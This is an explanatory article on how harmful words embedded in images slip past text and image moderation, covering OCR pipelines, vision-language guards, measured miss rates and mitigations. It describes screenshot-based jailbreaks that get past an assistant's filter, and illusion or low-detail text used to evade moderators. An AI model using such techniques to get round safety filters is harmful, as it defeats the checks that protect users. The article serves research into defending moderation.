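# Harmful text inside images: OCR and vision models in content moderation

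## Why can harmful words in a picture get past moderation?

Content moderation means checking posts, messages and pictures against a set of rules, and removing or restricting whatever breaks them. Online services rely heavily on software for this because of the volume. People put hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in a single quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta, which owns both platforms, is automating more of the work. Over the next few years, it plans to rely less on outside contractors and to keep people for the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals from users whose accounts it has disabled (Meta, 2026).

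Text classifiers and image classifiers do much of the routine checking. A text classifier scores written words for harm, and an image classifier assigns pictures to categories such as nudity or violence. Harmful words inside a picture can get past both, because the text classifier never receives the words and the image classifier may have no category for what they mean.

People often share pictures that contain words, such as captioned memes, screenshots of chats, and photographs of shop fronts and menus. Facebook's *Rosetta* (2018) already searched more than a billion public images and video frames a day for text and transcribed what it found, and Facebook ran hate-speech classifiers on the results.

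### One sentence in three forms

If a platform's rules forbade the harmless sentence "The green umbrella is by the door", a text classifier could score it when a user typed it into a post, because the classifier would receive the sentence as a string of characters. An image classifier would have no picture to score.

Now the user types the sentence into a notes app, takes a screenshot and posts that. The file describes a grid of coloured dots, or pixels. A grid of 1,000 by 500 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each, contains 1.5 million numbers, none of which stands for a letter. The text classifier receives only the user's caption, if there is one. The image classifier receives the grid, but it sorts pictures by what they depict, and dark marks on a white background don't look like nudity or violence. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers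 in text, receives both the grid and the caption. Current models can usually transcribe clear print, but that doesn't guarantee that they will apply the rule to it.

Finally, the user writes the sentence by hand on a card, props it in a café window and photographs it from across the street. A person can still read it easily. The text classifier does no better than before, and the image classifier now receives a picture of a café window, which if anything looks more harmless than a blank screen. The vision-language model has to find a small, tilted, unevenly lit card among the cups and reflections before transcribing it. Facebook's engineers also encountered this difference between overlaid and photographed text. They tuned Rosetta's artificial training images towards memes, which made it somewhat less accurate on text in photographed scenes.

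A moderation service that accepts pictures may not check them for every kind of harm. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free tool for developers, assesses hate, harassment and illicit advice only in text. According to OpenAI's documentation, a picture sent on its own therefore scores 0 in those categories, whatever words it shows. The 0 means the model made no assessment, but a developer could easily mistake it for a pass.

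### Reading the words, or judging the whole picture

One remedy is optical character recognition (OCR), software that finds written characters in an image and returns them as text. An OCR pipeline passes that text to a text classifier or a language model for a verdict. *Image Analysis OCR for Data and Content Compliance* (dybe, 2024), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, describes how Microsoft's own compliance product does this with images that employees share in Teams chats and emails. Such images had previously been a "blind spot" for the administrators who watch for inappropriate content. With OCR, an organisation can reuse the text rules it already has, but the classifier works from a transcript, so it misses any word that the OCR software dropped, and usually the rest of the picture too.

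The other remedy is a vision guard, a vision-language model trained or prompted to judge whether an image, with or without accompanying text, breaks a policy. It receives the words and the scene together, which matters when neither is objectionable alone. *Making MLLMs Blind* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divides its work into perception, where the model extracts what the picture contains, and reasoning, where it decides whether that content is safe. A vision guard can fail at either stage. It may miss the words, or it may transcribe them correctly and still call the picture safe.

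Some products combine the two approaches. Microsoft offers a service that analyses a picture, the text attached to it and the words inside it in one request. But the developer has to switch OCR on, and the service recognises at most 1,000 characters from the image. Most of the words in a screenshot of a long document can therefore go unchecked even with OCR on.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a moderation system failed to read the words in an image or read them and still made the wrong decision. In 2020 Instagram's automated systems removed a post that showed nudity to teach people the symptoms of breast cancer, although the platform's rules allowed such posts. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the removal and said the automation had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared on the image in Portuguese.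 In its *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, Meta accepted that the removal was wrong but denied that unrecognised words were the cause. It said its models took overlaid text into account but could not let through everything that mentioned breast cancer, because people had used the phrase to get forbidden nudity past the system. The models also had few genuine awareness posts to learn from.

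Public evidence doesn't establish which account is right, but better handling of the text did help. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that improved detection of breast cancer context in text, in place since July 2021, contributed to 2,500 more posts going to human review instead of being removed in one 30-day period in 2023. Words in a picture can show that it is acceptable or that it is harmful, so a moderator that misses them will remove some posts it should keep and keep some it should remove.

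### Who the picture is for

The effect of a missed sentence depends on its audience. On a social platform, people read it, and the harm grows for as long as the post stays visible. The Oversight Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024) concerns a meme posted on Instagram in September 2020, in which a cartoon character's speech bubble contained false claims about the Holocaust. Users reported it six times. Automated systems handled four of the reports, and either classified the post as acceptable or closed the report without review under rules that Meta had introduced to reduce its reviewers' workload during the pandemic. Human reviewers handled the other two and left the post up both times.

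The first of those human decisions came before October 2020, when Meta's rules did not yet ban Holocaust denial as such. The second came in May 2023, and Meta conceded that it was an error. Meta removed the post only after the Board had taken up the case. The meme had fewer than 500 views, but its history shows that moderation can fail even when human reviewers can read the text in an image.

When somebody sends a picture to an AI assistant, the assistant may do what the words in it ask. For harmful requests, this usually happens only if a filter in front of the assistant misses the text, and the assistant reads it and helps instead of refusing. Screenshots are attractive for jailbreaks (inputs designed to get round a model's safety rules) because the assistant can sometimes read text that the filter misses. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) described this risk when the company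 added image input to its assistant.

If the assistant cannot read the words, it cannot act on them, and the user gets a confused or irrelevant reply. Poor reading can therefore look like good behaviour in an assistant, whereas in a platform's moderator it lets harm through. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests 16 models, allows for this with a second compliance figure that excludes every case in which the model misunderstood the request.

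An image generator makes the harmful picture itself, so its operator can check both the typed request and the finished image. However, the image can contain words that the request did not spell out. Platforms can automatically find identical copies of a picture that a reviewer has already judged, but a newly generated image has no earlier copy to match. If the operator's check fails, the user can post the image on a platform where other people can see it.

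Sometimes no operator checks the picture. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) point out in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* that anyone can download an open model, run it at home and switch off its external filters. The platform's moderation is then the first check on the picture. When the researchers compared automated moderation tools with human judgements of generated images, most of the images the tools flagged were harmful, but the tools missed a substantial share of the harmful ones.

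### Counting the failures

In technical terms, that last result is high precision and low recall. Suppose a moderator checks 1,000 pictures, 100 with harmful words and 900 without, and flags 80 of the harmful pictures and 45 of the harmless ones. Suppose also that an assistant receives 100 harmful requests and helps with 15 of them.

| Measure | What it compares | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | harmful pictures flagged, out of all harmful pictures | 80 of 100 = 80% |
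| Miss rate | harmful pictures not flagged, out of all harmful pictures | 20 of 100 = 20% |
| Precision | harmful pictures flagged, out of all flagged pictures | 80 of 125 = 64% |
| False positive rate | harmless pictures flagged, out of all harmless pictures | 45 of 900 = 5% |
| Compliance rate | harmful requests the assistant helps with, out of all harmful requests | 15 of 100 = 15% |

Precision depends on how common harmful pictures are. If the same moderator checks 100,000 pictures of which only 100 are harmful, it still catches 80 of them, but it also flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or 4,995 pictures. Precision drops from 64% to under 2%. Harm that rare is realistic. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07 to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. A false positive rate that looks modest in a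 test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless pictures could make a moderator unusable on a platform.

The same report puts the company's precision in practice at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) defines precision as the share of removals that were correct, and adds that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything posted that quarter. A rate just under 0.1% would still mean nearly 100 million wrongful removals for every hundred billion posts, and Meta cautions that even a small fall in precision can mean a large number of mistakes.

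These figures cover all types of enforcement and do not count words in pictures separately. They also cannot be used to calculate the miss rate. Meta estimates precision by re-reviewing a sample of the content it acted on. Estimating misses requires searching the much larger body of content that nobody flagged, where violations are rare, so most of what researchers know about misses comes from test collections in which every picture is already labeled.

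Research papers on those tests often report an "attack success rate", which has two meanings. Li and colleagues use it for the share of harmful images that a model acting as moderator labels safe, which is a miss rate. Wang and colleagues use it for the share of replies in which a model acting as assistant gives substantive help with a harmful request, which is a compliance rate. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) also uses the term for how often an assistant produces harmful content instead of refusing.

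The two meanings of attack success rate can give very different numbers for the same model. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, has a rate of 98.6% in the tests by Li and colleagues and 2.17% in those by Wang and colleagues. These results do not conflict, because the first tests GPT-5 as a moderator and the second tests it as an assistant. As a moderator, it passed as safe nearly all of 1,700 harmful images that had been disguised from software but kept legible to people, a far harder set than a platform's daily traffic. As an assistant, it almost never helped with harmful requests, although GPT-5 also graded the replies. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests can still miss harmful images, so a low attack success rate as an assistant is no evidence that it would make a good moderator.

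## How often do image moderation services miss words shown in an image?

Commercial image moderation services can miss most hateful words, even plainly visible ones. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested six moderation classifiers on 23 pictures, each openly displaying one slur or short hateful phrase. Of the four commercial services, the best flagged five pictures and two flagged none. The two open-source classifiers flagged 15 and 16.

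These pictures were controls for a larger experiment in which the researchers disguised the same terms as part of ordinary scenes. They also made 39 control pictures of hate symbols, such as the swastika. They report the results as "accuracy", but because every picture was hateful, the figure is the share flagged, or recall. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Classifier | Hate category for images? | Hate terms flagged, of 23 | Hate symbols flagged, of 39 |
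|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | No | 1 (4.3%) | 1 (2.6%) |
| Google SafeSearch | No | 0 | 6 (15.4%) |
| Microsoft image moderation | Yes | 0 | 5 (12.8%) |
| "M-Moderation API" (Microsoft) | Yes | 5 (21.7%) | 17 (43.6%) |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | No | 15 (65.2%) | 9 (23.1%) |
| Q16 | No | 16 (69.6%) | 33 (84.6%) |

The safety checker is the filter built into Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Q16 is a classifier that researchers have used to find unsafe pictures in large collections of training images.

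### What the services check for

The low scores for OpenAI and Google partly reflect what their services cover. OpenAI's model assesses hate only in text, so its single flag among the 23 pictures must have come from another category, such as violence. Google's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* lists five categories (adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy), none of which is hate. The test therefore can't show whether the models underlying these two services could read the words.

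OpenAI's model and SafeSearch both do much better on material they are meant to catch. In *Old Tricks, New Models* (July 2026), Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues sent 1,000 pornographic pictures to each service. OpenAI's model flagged 91.2% and SafeSearch flagged 98.5%. A developer who had tried either service on pornography could easily assume that it would also catch a slur shown in an image.

Microsoft's result is harder to explain this way, because its *Content Safety Service* lists hate among the four categories of its image analysis. The image service in the test flagged none of the 23 terms but five of the 39 symbols. This is consistent with a classifier that recognises some emblems but doesn't read text, although Qu and colleagues did not test this.

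The "M-Moderation API" is Microsoft's multimodal service, which has optional OCR. Qu and colleagues do not state whether they switched OCR on. If it was off, the service had only the pixels, and its score says very little about how it performs for customers who use OCR. If it was on, the service probably had most of these short, plain terms as text and still passed 18 of the 23 pictures, which would suggest that it failed to classify the words as harmful rather than failed to read them. The service also returns a severity level instead of a yes or no, so any count depends on the level at which a tester treats a picture as flagged. Running the 23 pictures again with OCR on and off would be easy and would resolve most of this uncertainty.

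General vision-language models did better on the same pictures when the researchers asked them whether the image contained anything hateful, offensive or inappropriate. The two versions of Google's Gemini in the test each flagged 87% of the terms, and OpenAI's GPT-4V flagged 82.6%. GPT-4o flagged all of them, but the researchers had used GPT-4o to select the terms, discarding any of the 25 candidates that it did not classify as hateful. The open models ranged from 73.9% for Qwen-VL to 8.7% for LLaVA-Next.

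### How much 23 pictures can prove

A test of only 23 terms can show that a service sometimes misses plainly displayed words, but it gives only a rough idea of how often. If the terms were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for a service's recall would be about 7% to 44% if it flagged five terms, up to 22% if it flagged one, and up to 15% if it flagged none. The test therefore can't establish that Microsoft's multimodal service is better than OpenAI's. Q16's interval is 47% to 87%, which puts it above the commercial services on these pictures.

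Most of the terms came from a language model that the researchers had asked for common slurs, and the rest were antisemitic and anti-Muslim phrases from an earlier study, so they were not a random sample either. Real posts also rarely show a slur alone on a blank picture. They have context, which can make a word more clearly hateful or show that the poster is quoting it or complaining about it.

The bigger problem with the study's test of the two open-source classifiers is that it had no matching set of images with harmless words in plain view. A classifier that flagged every picture containing large lettering would have scored 100%. Q16's score of 16 out of 23 may reflect some understanding of the terms or a general tendency to flag images, and its behaviour in the main experiment makes the latter hard to rule out.

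### Words formed by the shapes of a scene

The main experiment used optical illusions. In a well-known harmless example, a crowd walks down a city street at night, and from a distance their clothes together spell "OBEY". Qu and colleagues studied this effect because people have used it to spread antisemitic and neo-Nazi material. They used an image generator to combine 62 hateful messages (23 terms and 39 symbols) with 30 everyday scenes, producing 1,860 pictures.

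Three members of the research team then labelled each picture independently, and the majority decided. In the first round, they looked at the original pictures and labelled a picture high visibility if they immediately noticed a message from the known list. In the second round, they looked at blurred and shrunken versions of the remaining pictures and labelled a picture low visibility if they noticed a message only then. The team discarded pictures in which they could not find a complete message. The annotators agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.783 (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

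This left 1,571 hateful illusions. Of these, 604 contain words, 248 with high visibility and 356 with low. The other 967 contain symbols, which were easier to see, with 783 rated high. The raters were experts who knew what they were looking for, so an ordinary user scrolling past would probably miss some of the illusions rated high.

The classifiers detected very few of the illusions that hid harmful content. The last column of the table below gives their false positive rates on illusions of the same type that hid a harmless digit.

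| Classifier | Hidden terms flagged | Hidden symbols flagged | Harmless digits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1% |
| Google SafeSearch | 1.0% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Microsoft image moderation | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0% |
| "M-Moderation API" (Microsoft) | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 3.3% | 3.6% | 2% |
| Q16 | 20.9% | 24.5% | 17% |

Microsoft's multimodal service flagged five of 23 terms shown plainly, but only one of 604 hidden terms. Making the hidden messages easier to see hardly helped. Q16 also had the highest recall on high-visibility images, at 23.4% for terms and 25.8% for symbols.

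Qu and colleagues read the last column as reassuring, since most of the models rarely flagged harmless illusions. But it also weakens the best result, because Q16 flagged 17% of the pictures with digits, compared with 20.9% of those with hateful words. If the harmless set is the 260 digit pictures that the researchers used elsewhere in the study, this gap of about four percentage points could easily be due to chance. Many of Q16's apparent detections may be reactions to something in the scenery. The gap for symbols is wider and less likely to be due to chance.

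The nine vision-language models did worse still. The researchers asked each of them three yes-or-no questions, with increasingly strong hints that the picture might hide something. Averaged over the three questions, no model flagged more than 3.0% of the hidden terms or 4.6% of the hidden symbols. The researchers then gave the models step-by-step instructions to ignore detail and look for the overall pattern, as a person does to find the message. For hidden words, eight of the nine models did slightly worse with these instructions, but LLaVA-Next rose from 0.5% to 10.2%, the highest score of any vision-language model in the study. It also flagged 9% of the harmless digit pictures, and it had flagged only 8.7% of the slurs in plain view. A model that answered "yes" about a tenth of the time regardless of the picture would produce similar figures.

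The researchers also asked the models to identify the hidden content, to test whether they had missed the message or misjudged it. GPT-4o identified the hateful term in 5.6% of the word images, and every other model did so in about 3% or fewer. The best result with digits, which give no reason for a refusal, was 9.5%, from Gemini-2. The models mostly fail to detect the hidden content, so a stricter hate policy or a better-worded question wouldn't fix the problem.

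### Why the models overlook the larger pattern

Qu and colleagues blame the vision encoder, which converts an image into numbers the rest of the model can use. In all the open-source moderation models they examined, the encoder is a vision transformer, and many use the one from CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million web images with their captions.

The researchers found that CLIP represented illusions of the same scene similarly, whatever message they contained. Pictures hiding the same slur in a forest and in a city street therefore had very different representations. The representations were also closer to the written description of the scene than to the text of the hidden message. When the researchers mapped which parts of one picture CLIP associated with particular words, the map highlighted the right areas for "truck" and "red bricks" but not for the hidden symbol.

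They argue that captions usually describe the most obvious things in a picture, so CLIP learned to represent those and ignore a second layer of meaning. Such illusions were also rare in its training images, most of which predate 2021. A person who suspects a hidden message can squint or step back, but CLIP processes the picture once, in a fixed way.

This account is plausible, but the 2025 paper's evidence for it is indirect. Researchers can inspect CLIP's encoder but not those of the commercial services. Also, a representation dominated by the scenery could still contain a weaker trace of the message.

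In *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read* (October 2026), Peng, Huang and colleagues found a trace of hidden text in the encoder output of Qwen3.5-9B, an open vision-language model. They tested the model on 500 pairs of pictures, with hidden text in only one picture of each pair, and trained simple classifiers on the encoder's output alone. The classifiers could tell almost perfectly which pictures contained text, with an AUC of at least 0.956 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Identifying individual characters was much harder, with a best AUC of 0.718 for Chinese characters and 0.612 for Latin letters. The encoder's output therefore shows whether text is present but contains only weak information about what it spells.

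Peng and colleagues also tested the role of fine detail directly, using hidden-text pictures from a real moderation system. When they blurred the pictures while holding the amount of visual input to the model constant, its transcription score rose from 29.2 to 67.0 out of 100, on a scale that gives partial credit for near misses. Increasing the contrast alone helped much less. Retraining only the language part of the model gave a score of 29.3 on the unblurred pictures, barely above the original 26.5. Retraining only the vision part raised the score to 71.1, and retraining both raised it to 88.6. These results are good evidence that the vision encoder is the main obstacle, at least in this model.

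### What blurring and retraining recovered

In the 2025 study, removing fine detail from the images before moderation helped models detect the hidden messages. Qu and colleagues tried a range of filters and found that blurring followed by contrast enhancement worked best. GPT-4o's recall on the illusions rose from 3% to 70%, and Q16's from 21% to 82%, without any retraining.

Those gains were measured only on hateful pictures. In July 2026, *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) tested detectors on the same dataset but included harmless digit illusions in the score. No single fixed filter gave a balanced accuracy above about 60%, where guessing gives 50%, because the filters also caused false alarms. The detectors differed from GPT-4o and Q16, so this result doesn't cancel the earlier gains, but 82% recall alone doesn't justify putting a blur filter in front of a live moderator.

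Shrinking the picture has a similar effect to blurring, and it appeared to solve the problem in early tests. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) tested 11 vision-language models on 112 illusions containing hidden words or objects. When asked directly, the models found between 0 and 5.4% of them. With the pictures shrunk, every model found more than 90%. However, when a model's first answer was wrong, the procedure allowed a follow-up question that named the hidden content, which may have raised the scores.

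Shrinking the image has worked less well on newer models. Peng and colleagues shrank pictures from the same collection to an eighth of their width and height, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose only from 5.4% to 33.9%. GPT-6 Astra's rose from 1.8% to 12.5%. When Chen and Soydaner tried shrinking with a small Qwen model, its accuracy fell from 17.0% to 2.7%, probably because too little of the picture was left for the encoder to use. An operator would have to test the method on its own model before relying on it.

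Retraining gave the best results in the 2025 study. Qu and colleagues combined their hateful illusions with about 1,500 harmless ones and trained CLIP to separate the two. When they left the encoder unchanged and trained only a small addition, the better of two methods caught 58.3% of the hateful pictures. When they also retrained the encoder, the best version caught 94.7%, with a precision of 93.1%. Because half the test set was hateful, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 7%, which is far too high for a platform where such pictures are rare.

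The classifier may also have learned to recognize these particular messages. The researchers divided about 3,000 pictures into training and test sets but do not mention keeping each of the 62 hateful messages in only one set. Most slurs in the test set had therefore probably appeared in training, hidden in other scenes. The researchers warn that the dataset may be too small to train a classifier without overfitting.

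Chen and Soydaner did keep the messages apart. Their system makes seven versions of each picture, learns which versions to rely on, and compares them with a library of known slurs and symbols. It reached a balanced accuracy of 93.2%. An operator can add a new slur to the library without retraining the whole system, but it is not designed to discover hateful text that isn't in the library. It also did worse in a stricter test on unfamiliar families of symbols.

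### Later tests of the same services

The 2025 results describe services as they stood at least a year ago. Sherry_Shao (2024), in *Multimodal Public Preview Blog*, announced Microsoft's multimodal service on 24 September 2024, and OpenAI released its moderation model two days later, so Qu and colleagues must have run their tests between then and their paper's publication. The researchers reported the weaknesses to the companies. None of the 2026 studies retested Microsoft's services, and Chen and Soydaner's comparison table reuses the 2025 figures, so it is unknown whether Microsoft has improved.

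OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2 June 2026) describes the same September 2024 model. The model's hate category still covers only text, as do all the performance figures.

Alecci and colleagues tested that service on a much larger set of 11,605 memes from Hateful Memes, a benchmark in which the meaning often depends on the caption and the picture together. They sent each meme as an image with no transcript, and the service flagged 1,337 of them, or 11.5%. The total includes harmless memes, which the researchers did not separate from the harmful ones, so this figure does not measure recall. As in the 2025 test, the flags must have come from categories other than hate, such as violence or sexual content, so a hateful caption on an innocuous photograph would normally pass.

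The newest general models, far newer than those in the 2025 study, also read hidden words much less accurately than people do. Peng and colleagues collected 1,076 pictures, mostly profile photos, from a working moderation system. Users had embedded web addresses, contact details and slogans in the coarse structure of the pictures, and the model reviewing them had reported no text. Six people who transcribed the pictures scored 98.6 out of 100, while Claude Opus 5 scored 22.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.2 and GPT-6 Astra 8.3. These pictures come from known failures, so the scores don't measure how often such text gets through in ordinary traffic. The pictures do show that by October 2026 people had used the technique on a real platform to hide promotional material that broke its rules.

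## How does OCR followed by text moderation work?

An OCR pipeline processes an image in several stages, and each can lose information that the next one needs. The OCR software can be small. The main text reader in PaddleOCR, an open toolkit from the Chinese company Baidu, takes up less than 100 MB, as Cui, Sun and colleagues report in *PaddleOCR 3.0 Technical Report* (2025).

*OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines OCR as faithful transcription, meaning that the output should contain all the text visible in the chosen part of the image and nothing that the image doesn't support. A moderation platform can miss harmful text if the software leaves words out, and may remove a harmless picture if the software invents them. Even a perfect transcript omits things a person would notice, such as who is speaking and what the picture shows.

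### Finding the text

Facebook's Rosetta first used a simple image classifier to estimate the probability that a picture contained any text. Only pictures above a threshold went on to the slower stages, so any words in the other pictures never reached a text classifier.

The next model drew a box around each word. It proposed many candidate boxes, scored each for how likely it was to contain text, and dropped the duplicates. Facebook's engineers cut the number of candidates from 1,000 to 100, which doubled the speed and slightly reduced accuracy. They also shrank pictures to 800 pixels on the longer side, because larger ones improved detection only slightly in their tests and took much longer to process. The average improvement can understate the effect on unusually shaped pictures, though. In a screenshot 3,000 pixels tall, letters 30 pixels high would shrink to 8 pixels before reaching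 the detector.

If the text detector misses a word, later stages can't recover it. *Beyond OCR Accuracy* (2026) tested a pipeline on degraded images with and without its detector. The pipeline scored 0.54 with the detector and 0.09 without it, on a scale that gives partial credit for near misses and where 1 is perfect. Part of that drop comes from the design of the recogniser, TrOCR. Bourne, Simbeye and Nockels explain in *The Character Error Vector* (2026) that OCR models typically handle one line of text at a time, and that TrOCR relies on other software to split the page into lines. It is therefore not suited to reading an entire street scene at once.

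### Straightening and reading it

PaddleOCR can straighten text at two points. Before detection, an optional module turns the whole image the right way up and flattens a warped page. After detection, a small classifier checks each line and turns any that are upside down. Without these corrections, the rest of the pipeline might fail on the tilted card in the café window. The corrections can also go wrong, and a builder who leaves the optional module off to save time will miss some photographed text. In 2018 Facebook still listed rotated and warped text among its unsolved problems.

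The recogniser then turns each box into characters. Rosetta cropped each word, scaled it to a height of 32 pixels and predicted the most likely character at every position from left to right. There are more positions than letters, so the raw output for the word "LEARNING" might be "L-EE-A-RR-N-I-NN-G", where a hyphen marks a position with no character. The software then merged the repeated letters and deleted the hyphens. For Arabic, the engineers trained the model as if the words ran from left to right and reversed the result afterwards.

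Facebook's engineers chose a recogniser that isn't limited to a fixed dictionary because it had to read web addresses, email addresses and many languages. A dictionary-based recogniser is more accurate when the vocabulary is known in advance, but it is less suitable for moderation because it would tend to replace a new slur or a deliberate misspelling with the nearest ordinary word.

A plain OCR transcript doesn't record the text's colour, size or typeface, and a crossed-out sentence may look the same as an underlined one. The transcript also leaves out how uncertain the recogniser was, unless the builder passes that on separately.

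*Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) describes a medical app that rejects a photograph when the OCR software's overall confidence is below 0.87 and asks the user to take another, so the language model that extracts the medicines never receives the doubtful text. A moderation system could instead send doubtful pictures to a human reviewer or a vision guard, because it can't expect someone who is trying to evade it to supply a clearer picture.

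An overall confidence score can hide one badly read word. If the score is an average over 20 words, with 19 at 0.99 and one at 0.30, it is about 0.96, which would easily pass a threshold of 0.87. That one word may determine whether the text is harmful, so it is better to keep a confidence score for each word.

Newer OCR models generate the transcript with a language model. In their survey, Li and colleagues list hallucination and omission among the main problems of this approach. In an extreme case reported in *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026), one vision-language pipeline added more wrong characters than the original text contained. A generated transcript can be fluent but wrong, which makes its errors harder to notice than the obvious garbage that conventional OCR software often produces when it fails.

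### How small errors add up

Suppose the recogniser reads each character correctly with probability p, independently of the others. It then reads a ten-letter word without error with probability p^10. The last column below also includes the cases with exactly one wrong letter, which have probability 10 × p^9 × (1 − p).

| Characters read correctly (p) | Ten-letter word intact | At most one wrong letter |
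|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 99.6% |
| 98% | 82% | 98% |
| 95% | 60% | 91% |
| 90% | 35% | 74% |

A recogniser that gets 90% of characters right damages about two in three ten-letter words. An exact-match filter would miss all the damaged words, while a text classifier that tolerates one wrong letter per word would miss far fewer.

A filter can build in that tolerance by counting how many single-character changes separate a word from one on its list. A classifier can also work with fragments of words. For example, "umbre1la", with the digit 1 in place of an l, still shares three of its six three-character fragments with "umbrella". A language model can often recover a damaged word from the rest of the sentence.

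Facebook measured how much its recall of words fell when detection and recognition errors combined. Ignoring capitalisation reduced the loss by only 6%. When the engineers also accepted words with one wrong character, the loss shrank to 63% of its original size. They concluded that many applications could still use these words.

Accepting near matches causes false alarms, particularly with short words, because many of them differ by only one letter. "Door" is one letter away from "poor", "moor" and "doom". Many slurs are short, so a filter that accepts any one-letter difference would flag a lot of innocent text. A classifier that takes the surrounding words into account should do better, provided that OCR reads enough of them correctly.

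Losses also compound across the stages. Suppose the detector finds 95% of words, the recogniser reads each letter correctly with probability p = 0.98, and the classifier catches 90% of harmful sentences whose key word has at most one wrong letter. If letter errors are independent, a ten-letter key word has a 98% chance of having at most one, so the pipeline catches about 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90, or 84%, of harmful sentences. At p = 0.90, it catches only 63%. Li and colleagues note in their survey that errors in one component affect the next and are difficult to correct across the whole system. However, engineers can test and upgrade each component separately.

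Real OCR errors are concentrated in the images that are hardest to read. A clean screenshot may be read perfectly while a blurred photograph loses most of its letters. Suppose the recogniser reads 90% of words without error and gets only 80% of the characters right in the rest. It still averages 98% of characters, but 91% of ten-letter words survive intact, compared with 82% if errors were independent. Someone who wants to avoid moderation can choose to post hard-to-read images, so accuracy on ordinary uploads may overstate how well the pipeline works against such users.

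### Putting the words in order

OCR software returns pieces of text with their positions, and a program must then put them in order. Reading from left to right and top to bottom works for a simple meme but not for two columns. If the left column contains "The green umbrella / is by the door" and the right column contains "Lunch is at noon / in the garden", a program that reads straight across produces "The green umbrella Lunch is at noon is by the door in the garden", which has every word right but mixes the two sentences together.

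PaddleOCR's document module first identifies the parts of the page, including separate articles in a newspaper. It then recovers the reading order with an improved version of X-Y Cut, a method that repeatedly splits a page along its empty gaps. This works well for magazines and newspapers, but a collage or a busy meme may have no clean gaps.

The usual measure of OCR quality, the character error rate, is the number of characters a person would have to substitute, delete or insert to correct the transcript, divided by the length of the true text. Bourne and colleagues point out that this rate can be misleadingly high when the software reads long passages in the wrong order. If the software divides up the page badly enough, the rate becomes meaningless. Their alternative measure separates text that the system missed or captured twice from text that it misread, so an engineer can tell which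 component needs work.

OCR can change the meaning of a text even when its character error rate is low. "The green umbrella is not by the door" has 37 characters, counting spaces. If OCR drops "not" and the space after it, the error rate is only 11%, but the sentence now means the opposite. Anyone choosing between OCR systems for moderation should therefore also compare how often each system's errors change the final verdict.

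A plain OCR transcript of a chat screenshot does not show who wrote each message, because it leaves out the position and colour of the bubbles. If one person sends an abusive message and the other replies "Please stop sending me this", the transcript reads as if one person wrote both. Someone who posts the screenshot as evidence of harassment could then look like the harasser.

### Cleaning, joining and scoring

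*Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) describes a typical way of preparing the text. The researchers ran PaddleOCR on memes, joined the recognised lines with line breaks into one string per image, and combined that string with the text of the post. They then cleaned the text, using procedures that varied by platform. The finished dataset has about 535,000 memes from X, Weibo and 4chan.

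Line breaks preserve a little of the layout. But once the text from the image and the post is combined into one string, a classifier may not be able to tell which words came from the image, which matters when the user has written a caption condemning them. Cleaning the text can also remove useful evidence, such as an emoji that turns an ordinary phrase into a threat.

A builder can avoid some of these losses by labelling each piece of text with its source and keeping its coordinates. Rosetta stored the location of the text with the words, so other systems at Facebook could use both. A standard text classifier accepts only the string, but the survey by Li and colleagues describes document models, beginning with LayoutLM, that take OCR text, its position and visual features as one combined input.

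The classifier then scores the extracted text for each type of harm. Text from a screenshot differs from the typed posts that such classifiers mostly handle, because it also includes usernames, times and button labels. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* on its moderation services says that the text check is more accurate with fewer characters, so a short threat may be harder to catch in a long screenshot than on its own.

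Text classifiers also make mistakes on clean text, which better OCR can't fix. OpenAI reports that its moderation model scored 0.950 for sexual content, 0.790 for hate and 0.747 for illicit advice on a test set drawn from public data. The measure combines precision and recall across all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1.

### Weighing the words against the picture

*Qianfan-OCR* (2026) criticises two-stage OCR for "irreversible loss of visual context". The paper presents a rival single-model design, so it is not a neutral source, but the visual context indeed can't be recovered from the transcript alone. However, a moderation system still has the original picture and can score it separately.

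The simplest way to combine the two scores is to flag a picture if either is too high. This catches a slur on a plain background and a violent photograph with no words. It also produces more false alarms than either check alone. If each check wrongly flags 2% of harmless pictures, and the errors are independent, the combination wrongly flags about 4%. It still misses a harmful meme whose words and photograph are each harmless alone, and it can't use the words to clear a picture that the image classifier has flagged.

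A system can instead have one model interpret the extracted text and the image together. Facebook's 2018 classifiers did this with text from Rosetta, the company's OCR system. *KidsNanny* (2026), a child-safety system, runs a visual check first, then sends the OCR text to a language model.

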